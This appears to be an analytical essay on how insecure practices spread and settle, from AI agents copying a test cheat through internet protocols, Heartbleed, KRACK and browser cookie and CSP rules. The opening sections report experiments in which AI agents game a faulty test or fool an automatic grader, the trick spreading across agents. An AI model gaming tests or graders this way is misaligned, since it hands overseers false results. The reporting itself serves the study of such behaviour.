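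Warnings from honest agents worked best before a cheat had been approved. With a warning in the team chat, 20 per cent of agents cheated when the cheat was unlabelled in the record, compared with 82 per cent when it was recorded as accepted. Repeating the warning also reduced cheating. In teams where the cheat was unlabelled, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 cheated after one warning, and 2 cheated after two warnings.

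The result varied greatly between models. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat, and never cheated. This doesn't establish a lasting difference between companies, because in an experiment by Hu and colleagues, which Vaid cites, an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. The result also depended on the problem. Vaid ran networks of 256 agents on two problems, with one agent in each network cheating on purpose. On the first problem, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. On the second, none of the 3,055 agents cheated.

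The faulty test also made cheating unusually tempting. An agent that obeyed the rule had to fail or give up, whereas a developer who adds an access check to a tool server normally still has a working server. The 94 per cent figure is therefore poor evidence of how often agents would copy an insecure example from a library. Vaid also tested only bad examples, so the experiments do not show whether a good one would spread as easily.

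Import AI (2026) describes a less controlled case at Google DeepMind, in which 100 agents worked together on 71 open mathematical problems and solved 37 in about an hour. One agent then found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through the library where the agents shared what they had learned, and within 27 minutes they had "solved" the remaining 34. According to Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, the researchers had given the agents a written rule against cheating, but 14 per cent cheated anyway, and about a quarter of the agents reported it. This was a single run with no comparison group, but it shows that a bad example can spread while many of the agents that see it object.

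### From an afternoon's work to an ecosystem

These experiments are better evidence of what people do first than of what they end up doing. In an ecosystem that lasts for years, attackers can target programs, customers can complain, and maintainers can notice that everyone is making the same mistake and change the library. None of this happened with the students' social network. A bad example may do its damage early and then disappear, or so many programs may come to depend on it that maintainers are afraid to change it. An eight-hour experiment can't show which will happen.

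An instruction may have less effect in practice, because the students had only one security requirement to remember, whereas someone who implements a protocol has to deal with a whole specification. The type of task also matters. Fulton, Lewis and colleagues had Python programmers write encryption code, look for problems in existing code, or fix them. The writing task revealed more of the security problems with the libraries and their documentation. That is a good reason to use writing tasks in experiments, but maintainers of a mature protocol spend much of their time reading and fixing other people's code.

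In *Stack Overflow Considered Harmful?* (2017), Fischer and colleagues searched 1.3 million Android apps for code from Stack Overflow and found it in 15.4 per cent of them. Of the copied code that they analysed, 97.9 per cent had at least one insecure part, according to the summary by Naiakshina and colleagues. These figures confirm that the copying seen in Acar's laboratory also happens in real products. They can't show what the developers would have written if they had found a better example, which is why the random assignment in the experiments is useful.

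Vaid provides some evidence that an AI agent's bad habit lasts within a conversation but mostly disappears when a new agent takes over. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat moved on to a new problem with an empty record, and 70 per cent of them cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. For a bad practice to last among agents that start afresh on each job, they probably have to keep seeing the example, for instance in a shared code repository or in the sample programs that come with a popular library.

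## How internet protocols settled their security conventions

The history of the internet's protocols can show whether a bad example survives for years, which an experiment that ends after a day can't. Most of these protocols come from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes its documents in a numbered series called Requests for Comments (RFCs). Simcoe measured the IETF's slow progress in commercial fields.

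### Running code and the contest with OSI

In the 1980s the International Organization for Standardization was developing Open Systems Interconnection (OSI), a full set of network protocols that rivaled the internet's. Delegates from national bodies negotiated OSI in committees, and several governments planned to require it in the equipment they bought. In June 1992 the board that oversaw the internet's architecture proposed borrowing an OSI protocol to deal with a coming shortage of addresses. Many participants in the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) were furious. At their meeting the next month, David Clark, a computer scientist at MIT, gave the talk that supplied the IETF's motto.

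Russell (2014), in *The Internet and the Advantages of Autocratic Design, 1970s–1990s*, quotes Clark's rejection of "kings, presidents and voting" in favour of "rough consensus and running code". Rough consensus means that a working group can move on without a vote once most people agree and the group has dealt with the objections. Running code means that a working program counts for more than an elegant design on paper. In the lines before the motto, Clark called OSI yesterday's "standards elephant" and warned the IETF that it had become today's.

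Russell's earlier article, *'Rough consensus and running code' and the Internet-OSI standards war*, treats the slogan in its title as a statement of both political and technical values. In an email quoted in Crocker's *A revolution in Internet point-of-view* (2026), Andrew Sullivan summarises Russell's view that OSI's governance was in an important sense more open than the internet's, whose designers had to satisfy only one customer, the US Defense Department. That customer, the free software and the networks already in operation all helped the internet to win, so it is hard to tell from its victory how much the running code contributed.

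Nothing in the motto is about security, and code can run perfectly well without a check that only matters during an attack.

Many specifications became Proposed Standards, the first grade of IETF standard, without any implementation, and Sheffer and Farrel (2016), in *Improving Awareness of Running Code*, add that some may never get one. The motto still led people to believe that the IETF never standardises anything until somebody has built it, which Bortzmeyer (2016), in *RFC 7942 : Improving Awareness of Running Code*, calls a stubborn legend. The IETF's routing area once required at least one implementation. It dropped that rule in 2006 but let each working group set its own, and the group responsible for routing between networks still required two independent implementations a decade later. The IETF also asks for two before it promotes a document to Internet Standard, its highest grade,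 but few documents get that far.

Sheffer and Farrel (2013) proposed, as an experiment, that authors may add a section to their draft listing the known implementations, how mature each one is and which parts of the protocol it covers. The IETF made this a recommended practice in 2016. Nobody has to verify the entries, and the editor normally removes the section before publication, so the finished RFC doesn't show whether anybody has built the protocol. Sheffer and Farrel expect early implementations to expose flaws and ambiguities, but they warn against using code in place of a clear specification. MCP requires a test before a change to observable behaviour becomes final, which is stricter than the IETF's general practice.

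### What the security documents changed

The IETF dealt with security mainly through written policy. In the mid-1990s, US export law restricted strong encryption, and companies sold weakened versions of their software abroad. At a meeting in Danvers, Massachusetts, in April 1995, participants agreed that IETF standards should use the best security available, whatever national policies required. Jeffrey Schiller set out this position in RFC 3365 in 2002. Strong security became a MUST for implementers, but users could still switch it off, and the policy left the default setting for others to decide.

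Early specifications for IPv6, the newer version of the internet's addressing protocol, required every device to support IPsec, which encrypts individual packets. Many devices never did, and most applications protected their traffic in other ways. In December 2011 the IETF reduced the requirement to a recommendation (a "SHOULD").

Eric Rescorla and Brian Korver wrote RFC 3552 (2003) to improve the security section that every RFC must include. They asked authors to assume that an attacker controls the network between two honest machines and can read, delete, alter or replay any message. Authors must then explain which attacks the protocol prevents, which it remains open to and which they consider out of scope. This made it harder to overlook an attack, though an author could still satisfy the rule with a sentence or two.

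RFC 7258, by Stephen Farrell and Hannes Tschofenig, followed in 2014, a year after Edward Snowden revealed the scale of surveillance by the US National Security Agency. It classes pervasive monitoring as an attack that designers should mitigate where possible. Protocol designers have to be able to explain how they considered it but don't have to adopt any particular defence. In 2016 representatives of the US financial industry asked an IETF working group to keep an older method of exchanging encryption keys that let banks decrypt and inspect their own traffic. The group refused. Its members had read the Snowden documents and might well have refused without RFC 7258, so it's hard to separate the RFC's effect from that of Snowden's revelations.

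All three documents mainly influence people who write specifications. Someone still has to turn the specification into code.

### Heartbleed

TLS (Transport Layer Security) is the protocol that encrypts traffic to web addresses beginning with "https". *Transport Layer Security (TLS) and Datagram Transport Layer Security (DTLS) Heartbeat Extension* (RFC 6520; Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams, 2012) defined an optional message that lets one computer check whether the other is still there. The sender includes some data, called the payload, and the receiver returns an exact copy.

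A heartbeat message has one byte for its type, two bytes for the payload's length, the payload itself and at least 16 bytes of random padding. A message of L bytes can therefore hold a payload of at most L − 19 bytes. If the stated length is too large, the receiver MUST discard the message silently.

Suppose the payload is "hello", which takes 5 bytes and makes the whole message 24 bytes long. An attacker sends the same 24 bytes but states that the payload is 65,535 bytes long, the largest number that fits in the field. A correct receiver subtracts 19 from 24, finds that the message has room for only 5 bytes of payload, and drops it. OpenSSL, the library that much of the web used for encryption, didn't check this. It copied "hello", the 16 bytes of padding and the next 65,514 bytes of memory into its reply. Those bytes could include passwords or the private key that proves a website's identity.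 The reply also broke a second MUST, which limits a heartbeat message to 16,384 bytes.

The written rule was available before the heartbeat code entered OpenSSL. Seggelmann, Tuexen and Williams (2011) circulated a late draft on 2 December, the code was added on 31 December, and the finished RFC appeared in February 2012, a month before OpenSSL released the code. In a forum post, *RFC 6520 and the OpenSSL Heartbleed bug share the same author*, JoelJacobson points out that the record of the code change names Robin Seggelmann, the RFC's first author. The post hints at bad intent, but there is no evidence of it. Seggelmann said in April 2014 that the omission was an oversight and that the reviewer had missed it too.

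A clearer explanation of the rule would hardly have helped someone who had co-written it. A reminder like the one that helped the students with their passwords might have helped, and the RFC's security section was an obvious place for it. That section has two sentences, and the second states that the extension introduces no new security considerations. The authors thank Rescorla, who had co-written the guidance on such sections, among others for comments.

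*The Matter of Heartbleed*, by Durumeric, Kasten and colleagues, estimated that between 24 and 55 per cent of the encrypted sites among the million most popular were vulnerable when the OpenSSL project disclosed the bug on 7 April 2014. The upper figure is based on their finding that 60 per cent of these sites supported heartbeats two days later and that 91 per cent of those ran server software known to be vulnerable. The lower figure is based on an earlier survey, in which 32.6 per cent of sites supported TLS versions that OpenSSL had added in the same release as the bug, and 72.7 per cent of those ran vulnerable server software. At least 44 of the 100 most popular sites were vulnerable. Hardly anyone used heartbeats, but operators could turn them off only by recompiling OpenSSL with a special setting.

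Several other libraries, including GnuTLS and NSS, either discarded the bad messages correctly or didn't support heartbeats at all. An outsider could also tell a good library from a bad one. Durumeric and colleagues scanned the internet with a harmless request that had a stated length of zero and no padding, which the RFC requires a receiver to reject. Vulnerable servers answered it. Anyone could have written this test from the RFC in 2012, and a conformance suite that included it would probably have caught the bug before release. (The scanner had a bad default of its own. It recorded a server as safe whenever the test timed out, so each scan missed roughly 6.5 to 10.5 per cent of hosts.)

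The first stage of the repair was quick because so many sites relied on the same library. Only five of the top 100 sites were still vulnerable after 22 hours. Among the million most popular sites, the share of encrypted sites that were vulnerable fell from 11.5 per cent on 9 April to 3.1 per cent on 4 June, with little progress after the first two weeks. When the researchers wrote to the operators of servers that were still vulnerable, those they had contacted patched at a rate 47 per cent higher than those they hadn't yet contacted. But attackers might already have copied a site's private key, and updating OpenSSL couldn't fix that. Of the popular sites still vulnerable on 9 April, about 10 per cent replaced their certificates within a month, and 14 per cent of those reused the old key, which made the replacement useless.

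### KRACK

In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens found a flaw in the specification itself of WPA2, the security protocol that most Wi-Fi networks used. WPA2 is part of a standard of more than 3,000 pages published by the engineering association IEEE. Researchers had published proof sketches for WPA2's main components in 2005, and the main remaining attack was to guess the password.

When a phone joins a Wi-Fi network, it and the router agree on a fresh encryption key through a four-message handshake, which Cremers, Kiesl and Medinger (2020), in *A Formal Analysis of IEEE 802.11's WPA2*, describe in detail:

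1. The router sends the phone a random number.
2. The phone replies with a random number of its own. Each side can now compute the key from the two numbers and a secret they already share, such as one derived from the Wi-Fi password.
3. The router sends a second key, for broadcast traffic. The phone installs both keys and sets its packet counter to zero.
4. The phone confirms, and the router starts using the new key.

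The phone encrypts each packet with a stream of bits that it computes from the key and the counter, so a repeated counter value produces the same stream. Suppose the stream is 0110. Encryption flips each bit of the packet where the stream has a 1, which turns 1010 into 1100. If the phone later uses the same stream for 0011, it sends 0101. An eavesdropper who can guess the first packet, perhaps because it is a routine greeting, can compare 1010 with 1100 to recover the stream, then use it to decode the second packet.

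To make the counter repeat, an attacker between the phone and the router blocks the fourth message. The router receives no reply, so it sends the third message again, as it should. The phone installs the same key a second time and resets the counter to zero. Vanhoef and Piessens called this a key reinstallation attack, or KRACK. The attacker never learns the key or the password.

The earlier proofs remained correct. They established that the key stays secret and that each side knows whom it is talking to, and the attack violates neither property. But they didn't model when a device installs the key, so they didn't cover installing it twice. Vanhoef found the problem when he reread the Wi-Fi code of OpenBSD, an operating system, and wondered what would happen if the function that installs the key ran again. The implementation helped him find a mistake in the specification because the programmer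 had to write code for a step that the proofs omitted.

Some products escaped the main attack because their makers had departed from the standard. Windows and iOS 10 ignored a repeated third message, although the standard required them to accept it. *KRACKing WPA2 by Forcing Nonce Reuse* (Vanhoef, 2017) lists both as safe from the main attack. They were still open to a related attack on the broadcast key, and iOS lost its accidental protection in version 11.

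By contrast, wpa_supplicant, the Wi-Fi client on most Linux computers and many Android phones, was worse off because its developers apparently followed a remark in the standard that suggested clearing the key from memory after installing it. That is generally sensible advice, since Heartbleed had shown what an attacker can do with the contents of memory. But when the third message arrived again, the client installed the cleared key, which was now all zeros, and an attacker could easily read the traffic. About half of Android devices had this version of the flaw at the time.

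A conformance test that required clients to accept a repeated third message could have made things worse, because Windows and iOS 10 would have failed it and the vulnerable clients would have passed. The Wi-Fi Alliance, which certifies products, planned to require a test for key reinstallation only after the attack became public.

Correcting the standard's text also took more than one attempt. Vanhoef and Piessens proposed countermeasures and the IEEE adopted a slightly different one, but in 2018 the two researchers found ways around both. Cremers and colleagues then built the first formal model of WPA2 detailed enough to reproduce the attacks, covering the handshakes, the encryption of ordinary traffic and an exploitable power-saving mode. Using a program that searches automatically for attacks and proofs, they showed that some of the later countermeasures keep the keys secret in their model.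 Product makers didn't have to wait for a new standard, because they could release patches that worked with unpatched devices.

Heartbleed and KRACK are poor evidence of how often implementations and specifications fail. People remember them because they were disasters, while a length check that a programmer remembered to include goes unrecorded. OpenSSL's own records are slightly better evidence. Durumeric and colleagues count 14 earlier flaws over 13 years that let attackers run code or extract information, and attribute two to weaknesses in a protocol and the rest to implementation mistakes. However, a library's records are naturally weighted toward its own mistakes, and a single flaw in a standard can affect every product that follows it.

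The cases also can't show what would have happened under a different arrangement. If web servers had used twenty encryption libraries instead of relying so heavily on one, Heartbleed would have exposed fewer servers, but there might have been many smaller bugs that nobody had time to look for.

### From Netscape's code to TLS 1.3

At some points in the history of TLS the code came first, and at others the written specification did. Netscape created TLS's predecessor, SSL (Secure Sockets Layer), for its own web browser and released version 2 in 1995. Later that year two graduate students, Ian Goldberg and David Wagner, found that the browser generated its secret keys from guessable values such as the time of day. That was a mistake in Netscape's program, but the protocol had weaknesses too, and Netscape replaced it with SSL 3.0 in 1996. SSL was already in wide use by January 1999, when the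 IETF published TLS 1.0 and in effect standardised Netscape's product. The working group made only modest changes to SSL 3.0, and TLS 1.0 messages carried the version number 3.1.

After that the specifications moved ahead of the most popular library, until TLS 1.3.

| Version | Specification | First OpenSSL release with support | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| TLS 1.1 | April 2006 | March 2012 | 5 years 11 months |
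| TLS 1.2 | August 2008 | March 2012 | 3 years 7 months |
| TLS 1.3 | August 2018 | September 2018 | 1 month |

TLS 1.1 corrected a weakness in how TLS 1.0 linked blocks of encrypted data, but for years the correction did little for sites that depended on OpenSSL, which did not yet support the new version. In 2011 researchers turned the weakness into a working attack. OpenSSL added support for TLS 1.1 and 1.2 in March 2012, but the same release contained the Heartbleed bug. Operators who upgraded promptly to get the safer protocol were therefore exposed to a bug that older releases did not have.

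Old versions also stayed in use long after the IETF had replaced them. Some servers dropped the connection when a browser offered a version of TLS they didn't recognise, although the specification required them to answer with the highest version they supported. Browser makers worked around this by retrying with an older version. An attacker could deliberately cause these failures and force both sides back to SSL 3.0. This made possible the POODLE attack of October 2014. The IETF prohibited SSL 3.0 in June 2015, 16 years after publishing the replacement.

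The TLS 1.3 working group developed the text and the code together. Companies built successive drafts into browsers and servers, and academics analysed the design before it was final. Cremers and colleagues describe that design as relatively easy to analyse and contrast it with WPA2. This cooperation also explains why OpenSSL added support so soon after the specification was published.

Trials of TLS 1.3 showed that many servers and some network equipment still failed when they encountered an unfamiliar version number. Waiting for every owner to replace them wasn't realistic, so the protocol's designers changed it. A TLS 1.3 client puts the number for TLS 1.2 in the old version field and gives the real version in an extension, which older servers ignore. Every implementation of TLS 1.3 has to include this workaround because of bugs in other people's code.

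### How tolerance turns mistakes into rules

Engineers long considered this kind of accommodation good practice. The robustness principle, which appeared in a 1980 internet specification, advises programmers to be conservative in what they send and liberal in what they accept. In *Maintaining Robust Protocols*, written for the Internet Architecture Board, Thomson and Schinazi (2023) agree that tolerance suited the early internet, when getting imperfect specifications into use mattered more than perfecting them, but they argue that it does damage later.

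One of their examples also comes from TLS. The message that opens a connection can carry a list of extensions, in any order. Some widely used servers dropped the connection if the last extension in the list was empty. Developers of client software couldn't fix other people's servers, so they made sure that a non-empty extension came last. From then on, anyone writing a new client needed to know a rule that existed only because of a bug. Because clients now avoided the bug, the servers' owners had little reason to fix it.

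Sometimes the specification changes to match practice. BGP, the protocol networks use to exchange routes for internet traffic, required a router to reset its connection after receiving a malformed update, which discarded every route learned over that connection. Many implementers chose a milder response, such as dropping only the affected route, and the IETF later wrote precise rules based on what they were doing. As with Windows and KRACK, the implementers who departed from the specification may have made the better choice.

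Thomson and Schinazi think a protocol tends towards one of two stable conditions. If most existing programs reject errors, a developer who makes a mistake finds out quickly and corrects it. If most accept errors, the mistake goes unnoticed and later developers have to accept it too. Compatibility with deployed programs then becomes an unofficial conformance test, which can override the written specification.

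Strictness has to be common to work. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer tests a new program against five others chosen at random. If 30 per cent of existing programs reject a particular error, the chance that at least one of the five will reveal it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83 per cent. If only 2 per cent reject it, the chance is about 10 per cent. A single strict program can have the same effect if it is so popular that every developer tests against it, which is probably the case for the largest AI applications that connect to MCP servers.

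Strictness can promote security as well as compatibility. Under HTTP/2, a version of the web's main protocol, a program can refuse a connection with inadequate encryption and return an error giving the reason. Thomson and Schinazi credit this with improving the security of deployed systems, and they believe that refusing noncompliant connections can motivate compliance with any requirement. That last claim seems too strong, because a program can reject only what it can detect. A server with the Heartbleed bug answered ordinary requests correctly, so those requests did not reveal the bug.

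The Internet Architecture Board approved the advice broadly but not unanimously, because some people in the IETF doubted that it applies in every situation. Thomson and Schinazi limit it to software that people can update. Rejecting a device whose maker no longer issues updates only cuts off its owner, and if enough people are cut off, the protocol may split into incompatible versions.

They place the strongest duty on early implementers because later developers will copy whatever the first programs accept. MCP's official libraries are in that position now. The Ruby library's maintainers could still decide in 2026 to reject input that earlier releases had accepted, but the same change will be harder once thousands of companies run servers that depend on the old behaviour.

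## How browsers settled their security rules

A web browser runs code from strangers. A news page may include scripts from an advertising company, a video service and several others, and the browser has to stop all of them from accessing the email account in the next tab. Browser makers shipped some protections long before anyone wrote a specification for them, ignored one specification that a committee had written, and left other protections to website owners, most of whom used them badly or not at all.

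### The same-origin policy

The basic rule is the same-origin policy. An address's origin is the combination of its scheme (such as `http` or `https`), its host name and its port, a number that identifies a service on the host. Take three addresses:

- `https://example.com/inbox`
- `https://example.com/help`
- `http://example.com/inbox`

The first two pages have the same origin, so a script on the help page can read the inbox. The third uses a different scheme, so the browser keeps its scripts away from the other two. The third page is also unencrypted, so anyone who controls the network, for instance in a café, can alter it. If browsers ignored the scheme, an attacker could add a script to that page and use it to read the inbox.

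The same-origin policy mainly restricts what a page can read from another origin. The page may still show that origin's images, run its scripts and send it data, because much of the web depends on this.

Netscape introduced the policy in its browser. According to Cybercultural's *1996*, Brendan Eich wrote the prototype of JavaScript in ten days in May 1995, and Netscape released the final version of Navigator 2.0, which included JavaScript, in March 1996. Navigator 2.0 could also show several documents on one page, so a script in one might try to read another. In Navigator 3.0, Netscape tried a different model, data tainting, which tracked sensitive values as scripts handled them. Barth (2011), in *The Web Origin Concept*, says that such alternatives proved difficult to implement at the time.

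Barth's RFC 6454 was the first general specification of an origin and appeared more than 15 years after Navigator 2.0. It says that the same-origin policy "evolved largely organically" and that the boundaries of an origin are partly a historical accident. For example, many universities put all their students' websites on one host, so the sites share an origin and the browser doesn't protect them from one another.

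Before 2011, browser makers had to work out the details from one another's products. Google's *Browser Security Handbook, part 2* compared nine browsers and found that port numbers wrapped around in four of them. If a browser kept only 16 bits of the number, it would treat port 65,616 as port 80, the normal port for web pages. Five of the browsers also let a web page saved on the user's computer read unrelated files there. RFC 6454 still lets each browser decide how to treat local files.

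In *Same-Origin Policy*, Schwenk, Niemietz and Mainka (2017) measured how much browsers still differed by running 544 test cases on ten browsers from six vendors. In each test, one web page loaded a document, script, image or style sheet, and the researchers checked what each side could read, change or run. The browsers disagreed in 129 cases (23.7 per cent). The researchers had deliberately chosen awkward cases, so the browsers probably agreed much more often on what ordinary sites do.

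One of the differences was a security hole in Internet Explorer and Edge, which let any page read another site's style sheets. Some sites send a different style sheet to logged-in users, so an attacker's page could find out whether a visitor was logged in to such a site. Microsoft acknowledged the bug.

Schwenk and colleagues blame the disagreements on the lack of a formal specification, but that can't be the whole explanation. Just over half of the differences involved the element that loads style sheets. Nearly all of those came from different implementations of Cross-Origin Resource Sharing (CORS), which lets a server allow other origins to read its responses, even though CORS had a written standard. On their website, the researchers recommend whatever most of the ten browsers did in each case, which makes existing code the standard wherever the text gives no answer.

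### The cookie standard that browser makers ignored

A cookie is a short piece of text that a website asks the browser to store and return with later requests, for example so that the site can recognise someone who has logged in. Netscape supported cookies in a test version of Navigator in September 1994 and described them informally on its website. *HTTP Cookies* (Kristol, 2001) recounts the IETF's attempt to write a proper standard. Kristol led the small group that did most of the work, which included Lou Montulli, who had written Netscape's description.

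The group kept Netscape's mechanism, but in February 1996 it identified third-party cookies as a threat to privacy. If a news page contains an advertisement from another company's server, that server can set its own cookie and then recognise the browser on every other site that carries its advertisements. The resulting standard, RFC 2109 (1997), required browsers to refuse third-party cookies, either always or by default with a setting that let users accept them.

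Advertising networks protested because many had built their businesses on tracking. The working group stood by the rule, but the browser makers left third-party cookies switched on. Kristol's group had assumed the browser makers would respect users' privacy expectations, and Kristol concludes, "Evidently we reasoned wrong." Users hardly ever changed the setting. In a study Kristol cites, they rejected fewer than 1 per cent of cookies in over a billion page views.

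The standard also had a compatibility problem, because it added new labels to cookies, and Navigator and Internet Explorer reacted differently to labels they didn't recognise. The next version, in 2000, therefore moved the labels into new headers. Websites would have had to send both the old and the new headers, which meant extra work for little benefit until browsers supported the new ones. Browser makers had little reason to support headers that few sites sent.

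The IETF gave up on the new headers in April 2011, when cookies had been in use for more than 16 years. In *HTTP State Management Mechanism* (RFC 6265), Barth (2011) set out to describe cookies "as they are actually used on the Internet" and observed that none of the three earlier descriptions had done so. Under RFC 6265, servers should send cookies in a strict format, but browsers must accept many that break it, so the tolerance that existing software had developed became a formal requirement.

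### How a new default spread SameSite protection

Browsers traditionally attached a site's cookies to every request to that site, even if another site had triggered the request. This allowed an attack called cross-site request forgery. Suppose a user logs in to a bank and then opens an attacker's page. A script on the page submits a hidden form to the bank requesting a money transfer. The browser attaches the bank's cookie, so the bank's server treats the request as if the user had sent it.

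In April 2016 Google's Chrome began to support SameSite, a cookie label that lets a site limit when the browser sends the cookie. The label has three values. In the table, POST is the type of web request that normally submits data, and GET is the type that normally fetches a page.

| Request from another site | None | Lax | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user clicks a link (GET) | Sent | Sent | Withheld |
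| The page submits a form (POST) | Sent | Withheld | Withheld |
| The page loads an image or a frame | Sent | Withheld | Withheld |

At first, only sites that added the label were protected. In 2019, developers of Chromium, the open-source project behind Chrome, proposed that browsers treat every unlabelled cookie as Lax, because web developers were "vulnerable to CSRF [cross-site request forgery] attacks by default". Sites that needed their cookies sent with requests from other sites could still choose None.

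Chromium's reviewers wanted evidence that the change wouldn't break the web. About 45 per cent of page visits involved a third-party cookie without the label, which looked alarming. But only about 35 per cent of people who already blocked all third-party cookies had made an exception for any site, so most of them could apparently browse without much trouble. The impact also seemed likely to be concentrated, because 25 sites accounted for roughly half the third-party cookies in a public survey of home pages.

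Microsoft found a more specific problem with logins. Many sites set a cookie containing a random code, send the user to a Microsoft login page, and check the code when the user comes back. Microsoft's page returned the user with a POST request, so the browser would withhold a Lax cookie. The site would then treat the login as failed and restart it, trapping the user in a loop. Microsoft couldn't fix this centrally, because every affected site would have to change its own cookies. Chrome's developers added a temporary exception that let the browser send unlabelled cookies with such requests for two minutes after the site set them.

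The Chromium Blog's *SameSite Cookie Changes in February 2020* (2020) announced a gradual rollout starting that month, with warnings in Chrome's developer tools and a way for companies to postpone the change. Google suspended the rollout in April because of the pandemic and resumed it in July. *SameSite Cookies* (Calvano, 2020) found that the share of cookies with the label rose from 21.4 per cent in August 2019 to 32.9 per cent in June 2020, when the new default was still on hold. Developers were evidently responding to the approaching deadline as well as to breakage.

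Khodayari and Pellegrino's *The State of the SameSite* followed 500,000 popular sites until March 2021. By then, only 18.94 per cent had adopted any of the three values, but the new default applied to the other 81 per cent as well, at least when their visitors used Chrome or another browser with the same default. Just 3.7 per cent of sites had switched the protection off by choosing None, although the figure was 18 per cent among the 1,000 most popular. In 2025, about two-thirds of the cookies that sites set for themselves still had no SameSite value, according to the Web Almanac.

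The change broke about 19 per cent of the features that relied on unlabelled cookies in cross-site requests. Most of the broken features (77.5 per cent) were for online advertising.

Lax also did not stop every attack. It assumes that sites use POST for anything that changes data, but on the top 1,000 sites 721 of 6,951 such requests used GET. Khodayari and Pellegrino confirmed that attackers could exploit 2.6 per cent of these, including some on Mailchimp and Pixiv. The two-minute exception created another opening, because an attacker can make some login services quietly refresh a user's cookie, which restarts the two minutes. Of the top 10,000 sites, 49 per cent used login services that allow this.

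Software libraries could also undo the browser's default. Khodayari and Pellegrino examined 25 web frameworks, five for each of five programming languages, and found that six offered functions that set cookies to None unless the developer chose otherwise. A developer who used one of these functions might lose the protection without knowing it existed.

The written standard came last, more than five years after Chrome had changed the default for good. *Protocol Action* (IESG, 2025), a notice from the IETF's steering group, announced the group's approval of a revised cookie standard on 2 December 2025. The editors' copy of the text, *Cookies* (Bingler, West and Wilander, 2026), treats unlabelled cookies much like Lax ones. It also permits the exception that Chrome made for logins, and cites "deployment experience" as evidence that two minutes is a reasonable limit.

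### Content Security Policy

Cross-site scripting bypasses the same-origin policy. If a website displays visitors' comments without checking them, an attacker can post a comment that contains a script. The browser receives the script as part of the site's own page and gives it access to everything in that origin.

Content Security Policy (CSP) is a written standard meant to limit the damage an attacker's script can do. A site sends a header that lists where scripts may come from, and the browser refuses to run scripts from anywhere else. For example, `script-src 'self'` allows only script files from the site's own origin and blocks code written directly into the page, where an attacker's script would usually be.

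Most sites also had their own code written into their pages. Rewriting it was a lot of work, whereas adding `'unsafe-inline'` to the policy made the site work again immediately. That setting also lets the attacker's script run. Other developers listed large outside hosts to load a single library, without realising that an attacker could use something else on the same host to run arbitrary code.

In 2016 Weichselbaum and colleagues at Google measured how well Content Security Policy worked in practice in *CSP Is Dead, Long Live CSP!*. They searched about 100 billion pages and found 26,011 different policies on 1.68 million hosts. Of the policies meant to restrict scripts, 94.68 per cent were ineffective. Fourteen of the 15 outside domains that sites most often allowed contained something an attacker could exploit. Of the hosts with a policy, 99.34 per cent got no protection against cross-site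 scripting from it, though some had policies only for other purposes.

CSP can also fail when the policy itself is sound. The same-origin policy lets two pages on one site read and change each other, so if only one has a CSP, an attacker may be able to attack it through the other. *On the Content Security Policy Violations due to the Same-Origin Policy* (Some, Bielova and Rezk, 2016) studied a million pages and estimated that at least 31.1 per cent of those with a CSP were potentially vulnerable in this way.

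Weichselbaum and colleagues recommended a stricter policy, in which the server generates a new random code for each page and the browser runs only scripts that carry it. That closes most of the holes, but every site still has to change its pages. By 2024 roughly a fifth of sites sent a CSP header, according to that year's Web Almanac, and most of the policies that covered scripts still allowed inline code.

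These failures happened because sites had to design their own protection, and the quickest way to get a site working again was to switch most of that protection off. Acar's participants did something similar when they pasted in code that accepted any certificate. The browsers generally enforced the policies they received, and the text of the standard was clear enough.

### Do Not Track

Do Not Track depended even more on websites. A browser with the setting on added `DNT: 1` to each request, asking the site not to track the user. Firefox introduced the setting in 2011 and other browsers followed. The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which publishes many web standards, set up a working group to define what the signal meant and how sites should respond.

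A site that ignored the signal still worked normally and still earned money from tracking. The browser couldn't tell whether the site had complied. In most places no law required compliance, and California required sites only to disclose how they responded.

In 2012 Microsoft announced that Internet Explorer 10 would send the Do Not Track signal by default. This had the opposite effect from Chrome's later change to cookies. The draft standard required the signal to reflect a user's own choice, so advertisers argued that they didn't have to honour one sent by default. Roy Fielding, one of the standard's editors, added a setting to Apache, then the most popular web server software, that discarded the signal when it came from Internet Explorer 10. The W3C closed the working group in January 2019 because too few sites had adopted the standard, and Mozilla removed the setting from Firefox in 2025.

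Chrome's default worked because the browser held the cookie and could decline to send it, whereas Internet Explorer's default only sent the same request to websites for more users.

Do Not Track's successor, Global Privacy Control, is technically almost identical, but California treats it as a legally valid request not to sell a person's data. In 2022 the cosmetics retailer Sephora paid $1.2 million to settle claims by the state's attorney general, including that it had ignored the signal. It seems a written signal can sustain a norm when someone punishes those who ignore it.

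Kristol describes an earlier idea that might have given privacy rules some force without a law. In the late 1990s the cookie working group discussed certified cookies. An auditing agency would sign a statement of how a site would use each cookie, and users could set their browsers to reject uses they disliked. Browsers could then have acted on promises the agency had checked, although the scheme's value would have depended on how well the agency did its job.

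### How the WHATWG ties its text to browser code

Browser makers now write many of the web's rules. Engineers from Apple, Mozilla and Opera founded the Web Hypertext Application Technology Working Group (WHATWG) in 2004 because they thought the W3C was neglecting the web that people actually used. Apple, Google, Microsoft and Mozilla govern it today. Its HTML Standard now includes the rules for comparing origins. It is a living standard, meaning that it has no numbered versions and its editors update it whenever they accept a change.

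Suppose two browsers differ on whether a page may read some property of a frame from another origin, and an engineer proposes a rule. The standard's editors normally add the rule only after the makers of at least two browser engines support it and none strongly objects. (An engine is the part of a browser that interprets web pages, and several browsers can share one.) Somebody must also have written tests and filed a bug report against each engine that doesn't yet follow the rule.

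The tests go into web-platform-tests, a collection that all the major browser makers share. Each maker copies the collection into its own project, so an engineer who accidentally breaks a rule usually finds out before the change reaches users. Each browser's results are public, so it is embarrassing for a company to fail tests that its rivals pass.

This arrangement prevents some of the failures in the history of cookies. The IETF could publish a ban on third-party cookies that neither of the two big browser makers intended to implement. Under the WHATWG's rules, such a ban would never have entered the standard. But browser makers can keep out a good rule just as easily, and RFC 2109's default was probably better for users than what the browser makers did instead.

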